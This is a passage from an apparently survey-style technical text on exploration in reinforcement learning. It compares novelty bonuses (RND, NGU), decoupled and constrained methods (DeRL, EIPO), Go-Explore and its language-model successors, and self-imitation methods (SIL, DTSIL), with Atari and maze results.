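RND's fixed target solves the problem of unpredictable outcomes, but not the problem of endless new images. Badia and colleagues showed this with the Random Disco Maze, where every piece of wall changes to a random colour at each step, so an agent moving back and forth between two squares keeps seeing new images. Agents trained with RND learned not to walk into the walls, which would have ended the episode, but didn't explore. Because the agent's actions don't affect the colours, NGU's learned descriptions leave them out. Agents using these descriptions followed each branch to its end, then backtracked to the next.

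The remedy has limits. NGU learns its descriptions from pairs of consecutive screens, so it may miss anything that the agent affects only after a delay. In Pitfall!, an on-screen timer may also have been a false source of novelty. NGU with a single policy scored 15,200 there without the RND factor and 9,400 with it, but in Montezuma's Revenge it scored 3,000 without the factor and 8,700 with it.

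Agents rewarded for novelty can also keep returning to danger. Once Burda and colleagues' agents had collected all the rewards they could reliably get, they often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Agents rarely survive long in these states, so the states may stay relatively novel.

### How large the bonus should be, and how long it should last

The maze calculation suggests that results should depend heavily on the bonus weight, and experiments confirm it. NGU did best on the hard Atari games with a maximum weight of 0.3, and worse with 0.2 or 0.5. In Mystery Path without the penalty, raising E3B's weight from 0.003 to 0.03 improved RetNet's success rate from 0.30 to 0.475. At 0.1, the two networks tested had a success rate of zero after 5 million steps, though each was run only once.

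*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2022) adds two related objections. First, the bonus for a state shrinks with each visit, so the reward keeps shifting and the critic has to keep correcting its estimates. Second, the speed of this decline has to be tuned. In the paper's tests, a bonus that faded slowly disrupted learning, and one that faded quickly had too little effect.

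They also object to the usual solution, which is to try many settings and report the best. Such a search is a form of exploration by the researcher, and it can steer an agent towards a reward that the agent wouldn't have found with the bonus alone. This matters especially for deceptive tasks, because someone who knows where the large reward is can keep adjusting the weight until the agent gets there.

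### One policy to explore and another to score

Even a well-chosen bonus can conflict with the task. Badia and colleagues demonstrate this in the Agent57 paper with a room of 15 by 15 squares, empty except for a coin. Picking up the coin earns 1 point and ends the episode. The best way to score is to walk straight to the coin, but the best way to collect bonuses is to avoid it and visit every other square. NGU, which used one network for both aims, got worse at learning to go straight to the coin as the bonus weight increased. With separate networks to estimate the values of the score and the bonus, it handled a much wider range of weights.

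Schäfer and colleagues separate the policies themselves. In their method, DeRL (decoupled reinforcement learning), an exploration policy trains on the game's reward plus the bonus and collects all the data. An exploitation policy never acts during training. It learns from the same data but sees only the game's reward, so changes in the bonus don't alter what it is trying to maximise. Since the data come from a different policy, the policy-gradient version multiplies each update by

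$$\frac{\pi_{\text{exploit}}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{explore}}(a_t|s_t)}.$$

For example, if the exploitation policy takes an action 90% of the time and the exploration policy takes it 10% of the time, the update is multiplied by nine.

DeRL was tested on two simple tasks in which moving towards the goal brings a small penalty and moving away brings none. In DeepSea, the agent descends a square grid and must step right every time to earn 1 point. A random agent manages this about once in 1,000 episodes with 10 rows and once in a billion with 30. In Hallway, the agent must walk to a goal and stay there, which conflicts with the novelty bonus because staying put isn't novel.

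PPO without a bonus averaged 0.00 on every version of DeepSea and Hallway, the same score an agent gets by always choosing the move that has no penalty. A count bonus raised the average to 0.84 on the smallest DeepSea grid but left it at 0.00 in Hallway. So a bonus doesn't always help an agent get past penalties the way it did in Mystery Path. A2C was less prone to the problem and scored between 0.28 and 0.67 in Hallway without a bonus.

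DeRL's main advantage was tolerating a wider range of settings. On the smallest DeepSea grid, two of its three versions came close to the best score for nearly every bonus weight between 0.01 and 100. In Hallway, all the methods remained sensitive to their settings. Average scores didn't clearly favour DeRL. On the DeepSea grid with 20 rows, A2C with a count bonus averaged 0.74 and its DeRL counterpart 0.42. Schäfer and colleagues attribute the unstable runs to the two policies diverging, which makes the ratios above extremely large or small. Adding a penalty for the difference between the policies reduced the problem.

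### Letting the algorithm set the weight

Chen and colleagues use a constraint instead. Their method, EIPO (extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization), looks for the policy with the highest total of score and bonus among those that earn as much score as possible:

$$\max_\pi\ J_{E+I}(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_E(\pi').$$

Here $J_E$ is the expected return from the game, and $J_{E+I}$ also includes the bonus. No one knows the highest possible score in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the score alone and compares the first policy with it. In effect, EIPO trains the first policy on $(1+\alpha)\,r^E + r^I$, where $r^E$ is the game's reward and $r^I$ is the bonus. It raises $\alpha$ when the first policy scores lower than the second, which gives the game's reward more weight, and lowers $\alpha$ when the first policy scores higher, which gives the bonus relatively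 more weight.

In a small test of EIPO, a goal at the top of a map was worth 1 point, and a corridor at the bottom held red dots that changed position every episode. The agent trained with PPO and RND spent its time among the dots and did worse than the one trained with PPO without a bonus. EIPO did better than both. Its $\alpha$ fell at first, which encouraged exploration, then rose once the agent had found the goal.

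On the 61 Atari games, EIPO beat plain PPO with probability 0.65, compared with 0.49 for RND. An RND bonus that faded on a fixed schedule reached 0.57, and a version of DeRL adapted to RND reached 0.51. On the games where RND was already better than plain PPO, EIPO's average was slightly higher than RND's, but the uncertainty was too large to tell which was better. EIPO still has its own settings, including the starting value of $\alpha$, and its gains were less consistent when it used a different bonus.

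These results are good evidence that EIPO reduces needless exploration, but weaker evidence that it escapes deceptive rewards, because the score-only policy it uses as a standard can itself get trapped. In the apple maze, that policy would soon learn to collect the apple every time. A policy that explored the treasure passage would then score lower, so $\alpha$ would rise and push it back towards the apple. The same could happen with the keys in Montezuma's Revenge, since an agent that saves a key scores less at first than one that uses it. Chen and colleagues' runs on that game lasted less than 100 million frames and reached at most about 2,500 points, too low a score to show whether EIPO would learn to save its keys.

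## Go-Explore: returning to remembered states before exploring

Go-Explore keeps a record of the places an agent has reached, returns the agent to one of them and explores from there, without giving a bonus for novelty. When Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) announced it in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, the best earlier method averaged 11,347 points on Montezuma's Revenge and had finished the first level in one run out of ten. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that bonus methods fail for two reasons, which they call detachment and derailment.

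### Detachment and derailment

Detachment means losing track of a place that is still worth exploring. Suppose an agent with a count bonus starts in a maze between two long passages, one to the left and one to the right. It explores the first 30 squares on the left, and the bonus there shrinks. Then a few random moves take it to the right, where every square is new, and it spends thousands of episodes there. Meanwhile, the network's updates overwrite what it had learned about the left passage. The unexplored squares on the left would still give a full bonus, but the agent can no longer reach them reliably, and the bonus on the 30 squares leading there is now too small for it to relearn the route.

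If the bonuses grew back, the agent could just detach again. An agent with no bonus is even more likely to detach, because it abandons any area that earns less than the one it currently prefers, as the agent in the apple maze abandoned the treasure passage.

Derailment occurs when exploratory moves keep an agent from returning to a place it already knows how to reach. Suppose the only route to new ground is a ledge 40 steps long, and any wrong step ends the episode. The agent has learned the route perfectly but makes a wrong, exploratory move on a fixed share of steps. If that share is 10%, it crosses the ledge in only 1.5% of episodes. If it is 1%, the agent crosses in 67%, but then explores on only one step in a hundred on the far side, where it needs to explore much more. A policy could in principle follow the route reliably on the ledge and act randomly beyond it. But neural networks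 are often overconfident about unfamiliar inputs, so the policy may explore too little beyond the ledge, and an entropy bonus adds randomness on the ledge as well.

The evidence for derailment comes from the simulated robot arm that earns a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. Even with a count bonus, PPO found no reward in 2 billion frames. Ecoffet and colleagues analysed 20 runs. In every run the arm discovered how to close both fingers on the object, but in 18 runs it did this at most a tenth as often as it touched the object with one finger. The arm had an incentive to grasp the object, because grasping earned some of the highest bonuses available. These counts fit derailment, but PPO might produce similar counts if it were just slow to learn a difficult movement. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves within 20 million frames.

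### The archive

Go-Explore groups similar states into cells and keeps an archive of the cells it has found. For each one it stores the best route so far and a count of visits. The archive starts with the initial state alone, and the algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a cell at random, favouring those that the agent has seldom visited.
2. It returns the agent to that cell with as little exploration as possible on the way.
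3. The agent explores from there. In the basic version for Atari games it takes 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that it keeps moving in one direction for a while.
4. The algorithm adds any new cells to the archive. If the agent has reached a known cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, the new route replaces the old one.

In the basic version, the chance of picking a cell is proportional to

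$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt{C+1}},$$

where $C$ is the number of exploration rounds in which the agent has visited it. A cell with 3 visits is five times as likely to come up as one with 99. The formula resembles the count bonus, but here it only decides where exploration starts. The agent never trains on it.

In a harder version of the apple maze, each square of the 40-step treasure passage offers four moves, three of which end the episode. An agent that always starts at the door and moves at random gets through about once in $10^{24}$ episodes. With an archive, it needs to find only one correct move at a time. Even if the algorithm picks cells with equal probability, it picks the furthest of $k$ squares on average once in $k$ rounds, and the agent then makes the right move one time in four. Getting through the passage therefore takes at most $4(1+2+\dots+40) = 3{,}280$ rounds on average. The squares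 leading to the apple slow the search slightly, but the apple itself doesn't attract it, because $W$ doesn't depend on the score.

All this depends on a sensible choice of cells. The general version makes them from the picture. It turns each frame grey, shrinks it and reduces the number of shades, so that similar frames become identical. Too much shrinking puts every frame in one cell, and too little gives every frame its own. The algorithm therefore keeps trying different settings on a sample of recent frames and rates each one by

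$$O = \frac{H}{\sqrt{|n/T - 1| + 1}},$$

where $n$ is the number of cells, $T$ is the target number, and $H$ measures how evenly the frames are spread over the cells, from 0 to 1. A perfectly even spread gets a rating of 1 if the number of cells is on target and 0.71 if it is twice the target.

The alternative is to define cells by hand. For Pitfall!, Ecoffet and colleagues used the room and the agent's position in it. For Montezuma's Revenge, they added the level and the keys the agent holds.

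### Three ways to return

The fastest way to return to a cell is to save the game simulator's complete internal state when the agent is there and reload it later, which puts the agent back immediately. The agent can also replay the stored actions from the beginning, but this works reliably only if the game responds the same way every time.

The third way is to train a goal-conditioned policy, a network that receives a target cell along with the screen. Ecoffet and colleagues call this version policy-based Go-Explore and train it with PPO. Distant targets are hard to learn to reach, so the agent follows the stored route one cell at a time, earning 1 point for each cell and 3 for the last. If the agent takes longer than the stored route did, the algorithm gradually makes the agent's actions more random. The agent therefore explores on the way mostly when it is stuck, which limits derailment.

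After returning to a remembered state, this agent explores with random actions half the time. The other half, it heads for new targets, such as a neighbouring cell that isn't yet in the archive. The agent discovered over four times as many cells by heading for targets as by taking random actions, because it could reuse skills it had already learned. DTSIL, a similar method covered in the next section, also returns to remembered states without restoring the simulator.

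### From a lucky route to a reliable policy

Exploring with a restored simulator produces a list of actions, which may fail as soon as anything in the game changes. A second phase, called robustification, trains a policy that can cope with noise. The agent starts near the end of a stored route and trains with PPO until it matches the route's score from there. The starting point then moves gradually back towards the beginning of the game. The agent in the apple maze would benefit in the same way from starting some episodes inside the treasure passage. For Atari, each policy learned from ten routes, found in separate runs, and was also trained to imitate them directly. Throughout, the game had a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action, which added noise.

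### Results on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!

The table gives average scores in the noisy version of each game. The best earlier results come from methods tested under the same conditions.

| Method | Cells defined by hand | Restores simulator | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | – | – | 4,753 | 6,464 |
| Best earlier result | – | – | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore | No | Yes | 43,791 | 6,954 |
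| Go-Explore | Yes | Yes | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Policy-based Go-Explore | Yes | No | 97,728 | 20,093 |

Using cells defined by hand, Go-Explore found all 255 rooms of Pitfall! and came close to the maximum score of 112,000 points. On Montezuma's Revenge it beat the human record of 1.2 million points, and only the time limit kept its score from going higher.

Without such cells, Go-Explore's score on Pitfall! was only slightly above the average human's. Agent57, the bonus-based agent from the previous section, scored much higher on that game but much lower on Montezuma's Revenge. Its games were easier because they lacked the action noise, and it trained for more than three times as many frames as Go-Explore.

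The very high score on Montezuma's Revenge also came partly from the designers' knowledge about keys. Suppose the agent can reach the same spot by two routes, using a key on a door for immediate points on one and saving the key on the other. If both routes end in the same cell, the archive keeps only the higher-scoring one and loses the saved key. Including keys in the definition of a cell prevents this.

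The selection rule in that version also adds 1 to the weight of the cell with the most keys at each location. Suppose two cells share a location, one with a key and one without. If both have 99 visits and no unexplored neighbours to the side, their weights are 1.1 and 0.1, so the algorithm is eleven times as likely to return to the cell with the key. The rule also favours cells with unexplored neighbours and cells on later levels. Ecoffet and colleagues found that better selection greatly improved results on Montezuma's Revenge, but they didn't report how much of the improvement came from the keys alone. No comparable rule substantially improved results on Pitfall!, which has no keys.

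### Why small penalties deceive agents in Pitfall!

In Pitfall!, the player collects treasures worth 2,000 to 5,000 points each in a jungle. Touching a rolling log loses a few points, and falling down a hole loses 100. These penalties are correct, since a good player avoids the hazards and finishes far above zero. But a beginner meets logs and holes long before it finds any treasure, so almost everything it learns discourages it from moving. Standing in a safe place scores zero, which is what PPO scored without a bonus. The agents in Mystery Path fell into the same trap.

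An exploring agent that falls down two holes per episode loses 200 points, so it has to find a 2,000-point treasure in more than one episode out of ten to do better than standing still. Many Atari agents are trained with every reward clipped to the range from −1 to 1, so a fall subtracts 1 and a treasure adds 1. With clipping, the same agent has to average more than two treasures per episode.

Go-Explore chooses which cell to return to based on how often it has visited each one, so penalties don't discourage it from going back. Penalties matter only when two routes reach the same cell. In that case, they help Go-Explore keep the route with fewer accidents. During robustification, it multiplies all of a game's rewards by the same factor instead of clipping them, so the reward for a treasure still outweighs the penalties for many falls.

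### Resets, hand-made cells and luck

The most common objection to Go-Explore is that the real world has no saved states to restore. Ecoffet and colleagues reply that researchers already train most agents in simulators, and that policy-based Go-Explore works without restoring states. The second reply is only partly convincing, because they tested the policy-based version only with hand-defined cells, so its high scores don't show how well it would do with neither restored states nor hand-defined cells.

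The reliance on hand-made cells is a more serious limitation. They raised the score about 40-fold on Montezuma's Revenge and 15-fold on Pitfall!. The picture-based cells can replace them on Atari, where a shrunken frame still shows roughly where the agent is. It's less clear what would replace hand-made cells in a text game, or in a game where the scenery keeps changing and a new frame may not show a new place.

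The third objection is that a saved state can preserve a lucky outcome. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a robot that has to cross a busy highway, with an overpass some distance away. If the robot can save its progress between cars, it will eventually find a lucky sequence of moves across the road. That route is shorter than the one over the overpass, so it replaces the safe route in the archive, even though no policy could repeat it reliably.

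A robot that had to walk back each time would keep failing on the road and would be more likely to learn to use the overpass. The algorithm could also record how often each return succeeds and avoid replacing a reliable route with an unreliable one, but the Go-Explore team did not test this. Luck caused little trouble in the team's robot task, where robustification succeeded in 198 of 200 runs. On Atari, the final policy sometimes scored lower than the routes it learned from. On Gravitar, for example, the score fell from 13,385 to 7,588.

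### Letting a language model choose

Recent successors have mainly changed how the algorithm chooses where to return. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) replaces the hand-made rules with a language model (GPT-4 in most of the tests). The model reads descriptions of the archived states, picks the most promising one, chooses the actions to try from there, and decides which new states to keep.

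Lu and colleagues tested how much each decision matters on three tasks. The agent had to combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, put one object next to another in a grid world, and find ingredients and cook a meal in a text game. The success rates come from 100 runs of the number puzzle and 25 runs of each of the other two tasks.

| Version | Number puzzle | Object task | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
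| Language model makes all three decisions | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random choice of state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Archive keeps every state | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| Classic Go-Explore | 38% | 4% | 0% |

Choosing actions well helped more than choosing states well. The comparison with classic Go-Explore is uneven because the agents had only 250 steps for the object task, while the classic method normally uses millions or billions. None of the three tasks has a smaller reward that could draw the agent away from a larger one, so the results show that a language model can speed up exploration, but not that it recognises a deceptive reward.

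Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems*, come closer to that problem. Their method, GLoW, gives a language model the five highest-scoring routes so far and has it rate important states both by the score already achieved from there and by what might be possible if the agent got past the current obstacle. In the text adventure Zork1, several routes may end at a troll in the cellar. Reaching the cellar has earned few points so far, but the repeated failures suggest there is something beyond the troll. GLoW returns there by replaying actions, makes three attempts and compares them, which can reveal that taking a sword earlier is worthwhile even though it earns no points.

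With 1,000 game steps and the small model GPT-4.1-mini, GLoW scored higher than Intelligent Go-Explore on seven of ten text games and tied on one. On Zork1 it averaged 73.0 points against 44.3. XTX, an earlier method that is related to Go-Explore and trains neural networks, scored 103.4 on Zork1 but used 800,000 steps. Without the model's ratings, GLoW's score on Zork1 fell to 62.0, though the results varied widely and each average covers only three runs. Making five attempts per state instead of three left fewer chances to move elsewhere, and scores fell on five of the six games tested. Kim and Hwang attribute this partly to local optima.

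Ranking routes by score brings back some of the risk of getting trapped, because all five places can go to different routes to the same small prize. The archive in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) has a similar weakness. The method favours states that have led to high rewards and gives a bonus to those it has rarely expanded, but it keeps only the 1,000 states with the highest rewards, plus the initial ones. In a large enough maze, it would first discard the empty squares on the way to a distant treasure. It does spread its search by excluding the ancestors and descendants of a chosen state from the same batch.

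### Looking for rooms the agent has walked around

Calling a language model at every decision takes a lot of compute. *TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) uses the shape of the explored area instead. An agent that has walked all the way around a room without entering it leaves a hole in its map of visited cells. TopoExplore detects these holes and gives the cells along their edges a bonus that makes the agent more likely to return to them. Larger holes get a larger total bonus. Each attempt from an edge cell reduces that cell's share of the bonus. After a set number of attempts, the algorithm drops the cell, and once it has dropped every cell on the edge, it marks the hole as sealed.

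This is the only change to Go-Explore, so the comparison isolates its effect. In 189 test worlds, TopoExplore found the goal in 167 and Go-Explore in 152. Where both succeeded, TopoExplore was faster in 97 worlds and slower in 54. On Montezuma's Revenge, it entered a surrounded room sooner in five of six cases, but such rooms are rare in that game and the score didn't change.

Carlson also built a version for simulated homes that walks to each target instead of restoring a saved state. A navigation policy trained on its routes succeeded 58% more often in unfamiliar homes than one trained on the shortest paths.

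## The Apple-Gold maze: what imitating one's own past does

Go-Explore uses its memory to choose where to explore next. Self-imitation uses memory more simply, by training the policy to repeat what the agent did in its better episodes. This directly addresses forgetting in A2C and PPO, which discard a lucky episode after one or a few updates. Whether it helps with a deceptive reward depends on which episodes the agent repeats.

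### Copying what turned out better than expected

The standard method comes from Oh, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Imitation Learning*, and goes by the initials SIL. It adds a replay buffer to A2C. When an episode ends, the algorithm stores each step as a state $s$, an action $a$ and the discounted return $R$ that the agent collected from that step onwards. After every ordinary A2C update, it makes four more updates on samples from the buffer, using two losses:

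$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\log \pi(a|s)\,\big(R - V(s)\big)_+, \qquad L_{\text{value}} = \tfrac12 \big(R - V(s)\big)_+^2.$$

Here $(x)_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. The first loss makes a stored action more likely, in proportion to how far its return exceeds the critic's current estimate. If the return doesn't exceed the estimate, the step has no effect. The second loss raises the critic's estimate towards the return and never lowers it. As the agent improves, its estimates rise, and old successes that no longer exceed them stop affecting training.

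At the fork in the first maze, the agent turned each way half the time. It found the treasure on one of every hundred trips down the passage that led to it, and its expected return was 0.55.

| Episode | Share of episodes | Return | Return minus estimate | Effect under SIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 50% | 1 | 0.45 | Weak copying |
| Treasure passage, nothing found | 49.5% | 0 | −0.55 | None |
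| Treasure | 0.5% | 10 | 9.45 | Strong copying |

A2C averages over all three kinds of episode and learns to prefer the apple. SIL leaves out the failed trips. A treasure episode then pushes the policy 21 times as hard as an apple episode, but apple episodes are 100 times as common, so with uniform sampling their total push would still be nearly five times as large. Oh, Guo and colleagues (2018) therefore sample the steps with the largest gaps more often. If the sampling probability were exactly proportional to the gap, the total push toward the treasure would be more than four times the push toward the apple. With the milder weighting listed in their *Supplementary Material* for hard Atari games, the two are about equal. The second loss also helps, because once the critic's estimate at the fork exceeds 1, SIL ignores apple episodes.

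All this assumes that the buffer contains a treasure episode. If it doesn't, SIL copies only the apple episodes, and the agent learns to go for the apples sooner than it would with A2C alone.

The theoretical argument for SIL is that, in a deterministic environment, a past return is a lower bound on what the best policy can achieve after taking the same action in the same state. A return above the current estimate therefore means that the estimate is too low. Oh and colleagues show that SIL's loss functions amount to a form of Q-learning that uses such bounds, as the weight of the entropy bonus approaches zero. The argument fails when outcomes are random. A bet that wins 10 points one time in ten and loses 5 otherwise loses 3.5 points on average, but SIL would copy the wins and ignore the losses. Go-Explore has the same weakness when it saves a trajectory that crossed a highway safely only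 by luck.

### How repetition can lead somewhere new

Repeating old behaviour can help an agent explore by taking it to places from which new rewards are easier to find. In Montezuma's Revenge, Oh and colleagues saw A2C occasionally pick up the first key without learning to do so consistently. If an agent gets the key in one episode out of 1,000 and, once it has the key, reaches the door one time in 1,000, it will open the door about once in a million episodes. Learning to get the key every time would raise that to about once in 1,000 episodes.

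Oh and colleagues compared A2C plus SIL with three actor-critic agents that used count bonuses. The last column gives the best score among those three.

| Game | A2C with SIL | Best agent with a count bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,500 | 273 |
| Freeway | 34 | 33 |
| Hero | 33,069 | 28,000 |
| Private Eye | 8,684 | 200 |
| Gravitar | 2,722 | 1,600 |
| Frostbite | 6,439 | 5,214 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,400 |

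SIL did best on six of the seven games without any bonus for novelty. The exception was Venture, where the agent never scored during training and so had nothing to imitate. The comparison makes SIL look stronger on Montezuma's Revenge than it should, because it covers only actor-critic agents. It leaves out the DQN agent with pseudo-counts, which had already scored 6,600 in its best game.

Across 49 Atari games, SIL raised A2C's median score from 96.1% to 138.7% of the human level after 200 million frames. It improved A2C on 35 of the games, including many where exploration is easy. A version that sampled the same experience but corrected for the difference between old and new policies reached a median of only 46.8%, so replaying old data doesn't by itself explain the gain.

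SIL also improved PPO on Swimmer, Walker2d and Ant, three of six simulated robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. These tasks normally give a reward at every step. When Oh and colleagues gave the accumulated reward only every 20 steps, PPO did worse with and without SIL, but SIL's advantage grew. This fits the idea that SIL helps most when good episodes are rare.

On a few games, including James Bond and Star Gunner, SIL learned quickly at first and then got stuck. By the paper's measure of relative performance, it finished 23% below A2C on James Bond and 45% below on Star Gunner. Making fewer SIL updates, or giving them less weight later in training, solved the problem.

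Oh and colleagues also tested self-imitation learning (SIL) in a small maze where the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and collect a treasure. A2C alone kept stopping after opening the door, while A2C with SIL quickly learned the whole sequence. They then put two apples worth 1 point each near the start, and many agents learned to collect only the apples. In this version, only the agent with both SIL and a count bonus consistently learned to collect everything. The bonus made the agent more likely to find the treasure, and SIL let it repeat the discovery.

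### Apples, rock and gold

*Self-Imitation Learning via Trajectory-Conditioned Policy for Hard-Exploration Tasks* (Guo, Choi and colleagues, 2019) isolated the failure in a maze called the Apple-Gold domain, a grid of 17 by 13 squares. The agent starts at a random place in the bottom left corner. Two nearby apples are worth 1 point each. The gold is worth 10 points, but the agent must cross rock to reach it and loses 0.05 points for each step on rock. An episode ends when the agent takes the gold or after 45 steps. The best possible return is 8.5, which is 10 points for the gold minus 1.5 points for 30 steps on rock.

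The reward is correct, since crossing the rock is worth it, but an agent that turns back halfway has only lost points. Guo and colleagues ran each method five times:

| Method | Average return | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with SIL | 2 | Collects both apples |
| PPO with a count bonus | 4 | Finds the gold occasionally, rarely repeats it |
| DTSIL | About 8.5 | Crosses the rock to the gold |

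PPO with SIL found the apples first, and its buffer filled with routes around the starting corner. Copying these routes kept the agent in that corner, which added more such routes to the buffer. Guo and colleagues tried four rates of SIL updates and reported the best result, so poor tuning wasn't the cause.

PPO with a count bonus had a different problem. Its best episodes earned about 8.5, so it had found the best route, but it couldn't repeat it reliably. The bonus weight that worked best was 10, which made the first visit to a new state worth as much as the gold. Even the hundredth visit earned a bonus of 1, as much as an apple. The bonuses therefore rewarded the agent for going elsewhere until they faded, and by then it could have forgotten the route to the gold.

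In another experiment, Guo and colleagues compared two agents that both tried to maximize the score plus the count bonus. One trained with PPO, and the other imitated the past trajectories with the highest total. In each case, three of five runs found the 8.5-point route to the gold. The imitating agent learned to repeat it in all three, while the PPO agent went back to the apples. Imitation therefore prevented forgetting, but it did not increase the number of runs that found the gold.

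### DTSIL step by step

Guo and colleagues' own method, DTSIL (diverse trajectory-conditioned self-imitation learning), imitates routes to many different places instead of only the ones that scored well. A round of training goes like this:

1. The algorithm describes each state by the agent's position and the points it has gained so far, leaving out penalties. States with nearly the same description form a cluster.
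2. The buffer works like Go-Explore's archive. For each cluster, it keeps a visitation count $n$ and the best trajectory that ends there, meaning the one with the highest total reward or, if rewards are equal, the fewest steps.
3. It picks a stored trajectory $g$ as a demonstration. In exploration mode, it favours rarely visited clusters, as Go-Explore does, and picks each trajectory with a probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In imitation mode, the algorithm picks one of the highest-scoring trajectories.
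4. The agent plays an episode with a policy that receives the demonstration as an extra input. At each step it earns a reward for keeping to the route.
5. PPO updates the policy using those rewards.
6. A supervised loss trains the policy to predict the actions in stored trajectories.

The policy, $\pi(a_t \mid e_{\le t}, o_t, g)$, depends on the states the agent has passed through in this episode ($e_{\le t}$), its current observation ($o_t$) and the demonstration ($g$). Its design comes from machine translation. A recurrent network processes the demonstration one item at a time, and an attention mechanism weights each part by its relevance to the agent's current position. In the maze, the agent gave the most weight to states a few steps ahead of it. Because the demonstration specifies which route to follow, a single network can learn to follow hundreds of routes, and learning a new one needn't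 erase an old one.

The reward in step 4 is

$$r_t^{\text{DTSIL}} = \begin{cases} f(r_t) + 0.1 & \text{if the new state matches one of the next } \Delta t \text{ states on the route,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $r_t$ is the reward from the environment and $f$ rescales it. The agent may skip up to $\Delta t - 1$ states, so it can take shortcuts and recover from small deviations. Once it reaches the end of the route, every further reward is zero. Nothing then favours one action over another, so the agent explores at random until the episode ends.

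This formula also changes what the apples and the rock are worth. In the Apple-Gold maze, $f$ leaves rewards unchanged, so a step on rock that follows the demonstration earns $0.1 - 0.05 = 0.05$, and the penalty no longer discourages the agent. An apple off the route earns nothing, so the agent can't improve its training reward by abandoning a route across the rock for the apples.

The supervised loss in step 6 is $-\log \pi(a_t \mid e_{\le t}, o_t, g)$, where $g$ is a stored trajectory and $a_t$ is the action the agent took at that point in it. Unlike the imitation reward, this loss gives the network the correct action at every step, even on routes the agent can't yet follow. The algorithm makes ten of these updates per round until the network predicts at least 75% of the actions correctly, and one per round after that.

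In round $i$ of $I$, the agent uses imitation mode with probability $i/I$ and exploration mode otherwise, so it spends the first rounds almost entirely exploring and the last ones repeating its best trajectories. In the Apple-Gold maze, it imitated only the best trajectory, because the buffer might hold just one route to the gold. If it hadn't found the gold by the middle of training, half of its demonstrations at that point would have been routes to the apples. The method therefore still depends on the agent having enough time to explore before it mostly imitates.

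### Why keep routes that have earned little

An agent that has taken 15 steps across the rock has lost 0.75 points. A buffer that ranked trajectories by score would place this agent's trajectory below standing still and far below collecting an apple. DTSIL keeps it because it is the best known route to the square where it ends, halfway across the rock on the way to the gold. Eventually the algorithm picks it as a demonstration, and the agent follows it and then takes a few random steps. Some of those steps reach new squares, which the buffer also stores. The agent thus extends its range a little at a time, as Go-Explore does, but by learning the route instead of restoring a saved state.

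SIL can't build up a route like this. Near the start, an agent that usually collects both apples has an estimated return of about 2, so SIL doesn't imitate any trip across the rock that stops short of the gold.

It also matters that the description of a state includes the points gained so far. Suppose the agent can reach the same square with two apples or with none. These states belong to different clusters, so the route with the apples doesn't replace the shorter one without them, which leaves more time to reach the gold. In Montezuma's Revenge, the points can also distinguish an agent that saved its key from one that used it on a door, though you can't always tell from the score what the agent is carrying. The hand-made key counts in Go-Explore's cells serve a similar purpose.

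In the Apple-Gold maze, Guo and colleagues ended up with about 400 stored trajectories, which took up around 10 megabytes. Two alternatives did worse. One replayed the stored actions exactly, without training a policy, but the starting position varied, so the same actions led to different places. The other, from an earlier paper on self-imitation, trained eight policies at once and pushed them to differ. Guo and colleagues report that the eight policies covered different parts of the maze, but none explored well enough to find the best route.

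### Atari results

For Atari games, Guo and colleagues also gave DTSIL a count bonus, because random moves at the end of a demonstration weren't enough. Like the PPO agent with a count bonus described earlier, DTSIL used the agent's position from the game's memory.

| Method | Frames (billions) | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C with SIL | 0.2 | 2,500 | – | 0 |
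| PPO with a count bonus | 3.2 | 12,338 | 0 | 1,817 |
| DTSIL with a count bonus | 3.2 | 22,616 | 12,446 | 2,011 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, DTSIL scored less than PPO early in training, because it was practising routes to many places instead of collecting the nearest points. Later it found a way through the first level, which PPO never did. Replacing the score in the state description with the level and the number of keys raised its average score to about 29,800. That description produces fewer clusters, so the agent spends less time on states that differ only in score.

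Pitfall! is the clearest case of escape from small penalties. PPO with the bonus ended at zero, while DTSIL stored routes that had lost points and followed them until they led to treasure. The function $f$, which removes negative rewards and caps positive ones on Atari games, may partly explain DTSIL's success. Because of $f$, falling down a hole did not reduce the reward the agent trained on, although the penalty still counted when the buffer compared two routes to the same place.

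The method's components depend heavily on one another. In a small test with as few as one run per version, the full method scored 26,314 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 10,112 without the supervised loss and 5,712 without the count bonus. Both reduced versions scored below PPO with the bonus alone, which reached 12,338. Imitating diverse trajectories was therefore not enough on this game, although it had been in the maze. Each main score came from three runs, and results varied widely between them depending on whether the agent happened to find one of the large rewards.

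### Learned descriptions and other limits

DTSIL needs a description of each state that shows where the agent is, and outside a simulator there may be no game memory to read it from. Guo and colleagues tried a description learned by PPO+CoEX, the agent that locates itself on the screen. The learned description couldn't distinguish some dark rooms on the bottom floor of Montezuma's Revenge, which could mislead a policy that depended on it. They therefore gave the policy sequences of actual screens as demonstrations and used the learned description only to group states and decide when the agent had earned the imitation reward. With this change, DTSIL still reached the second level and scored more than 20,000. This is better evidence than policy-based Go-Explore provides that a method can work without hand-made information, though it covers only one game.

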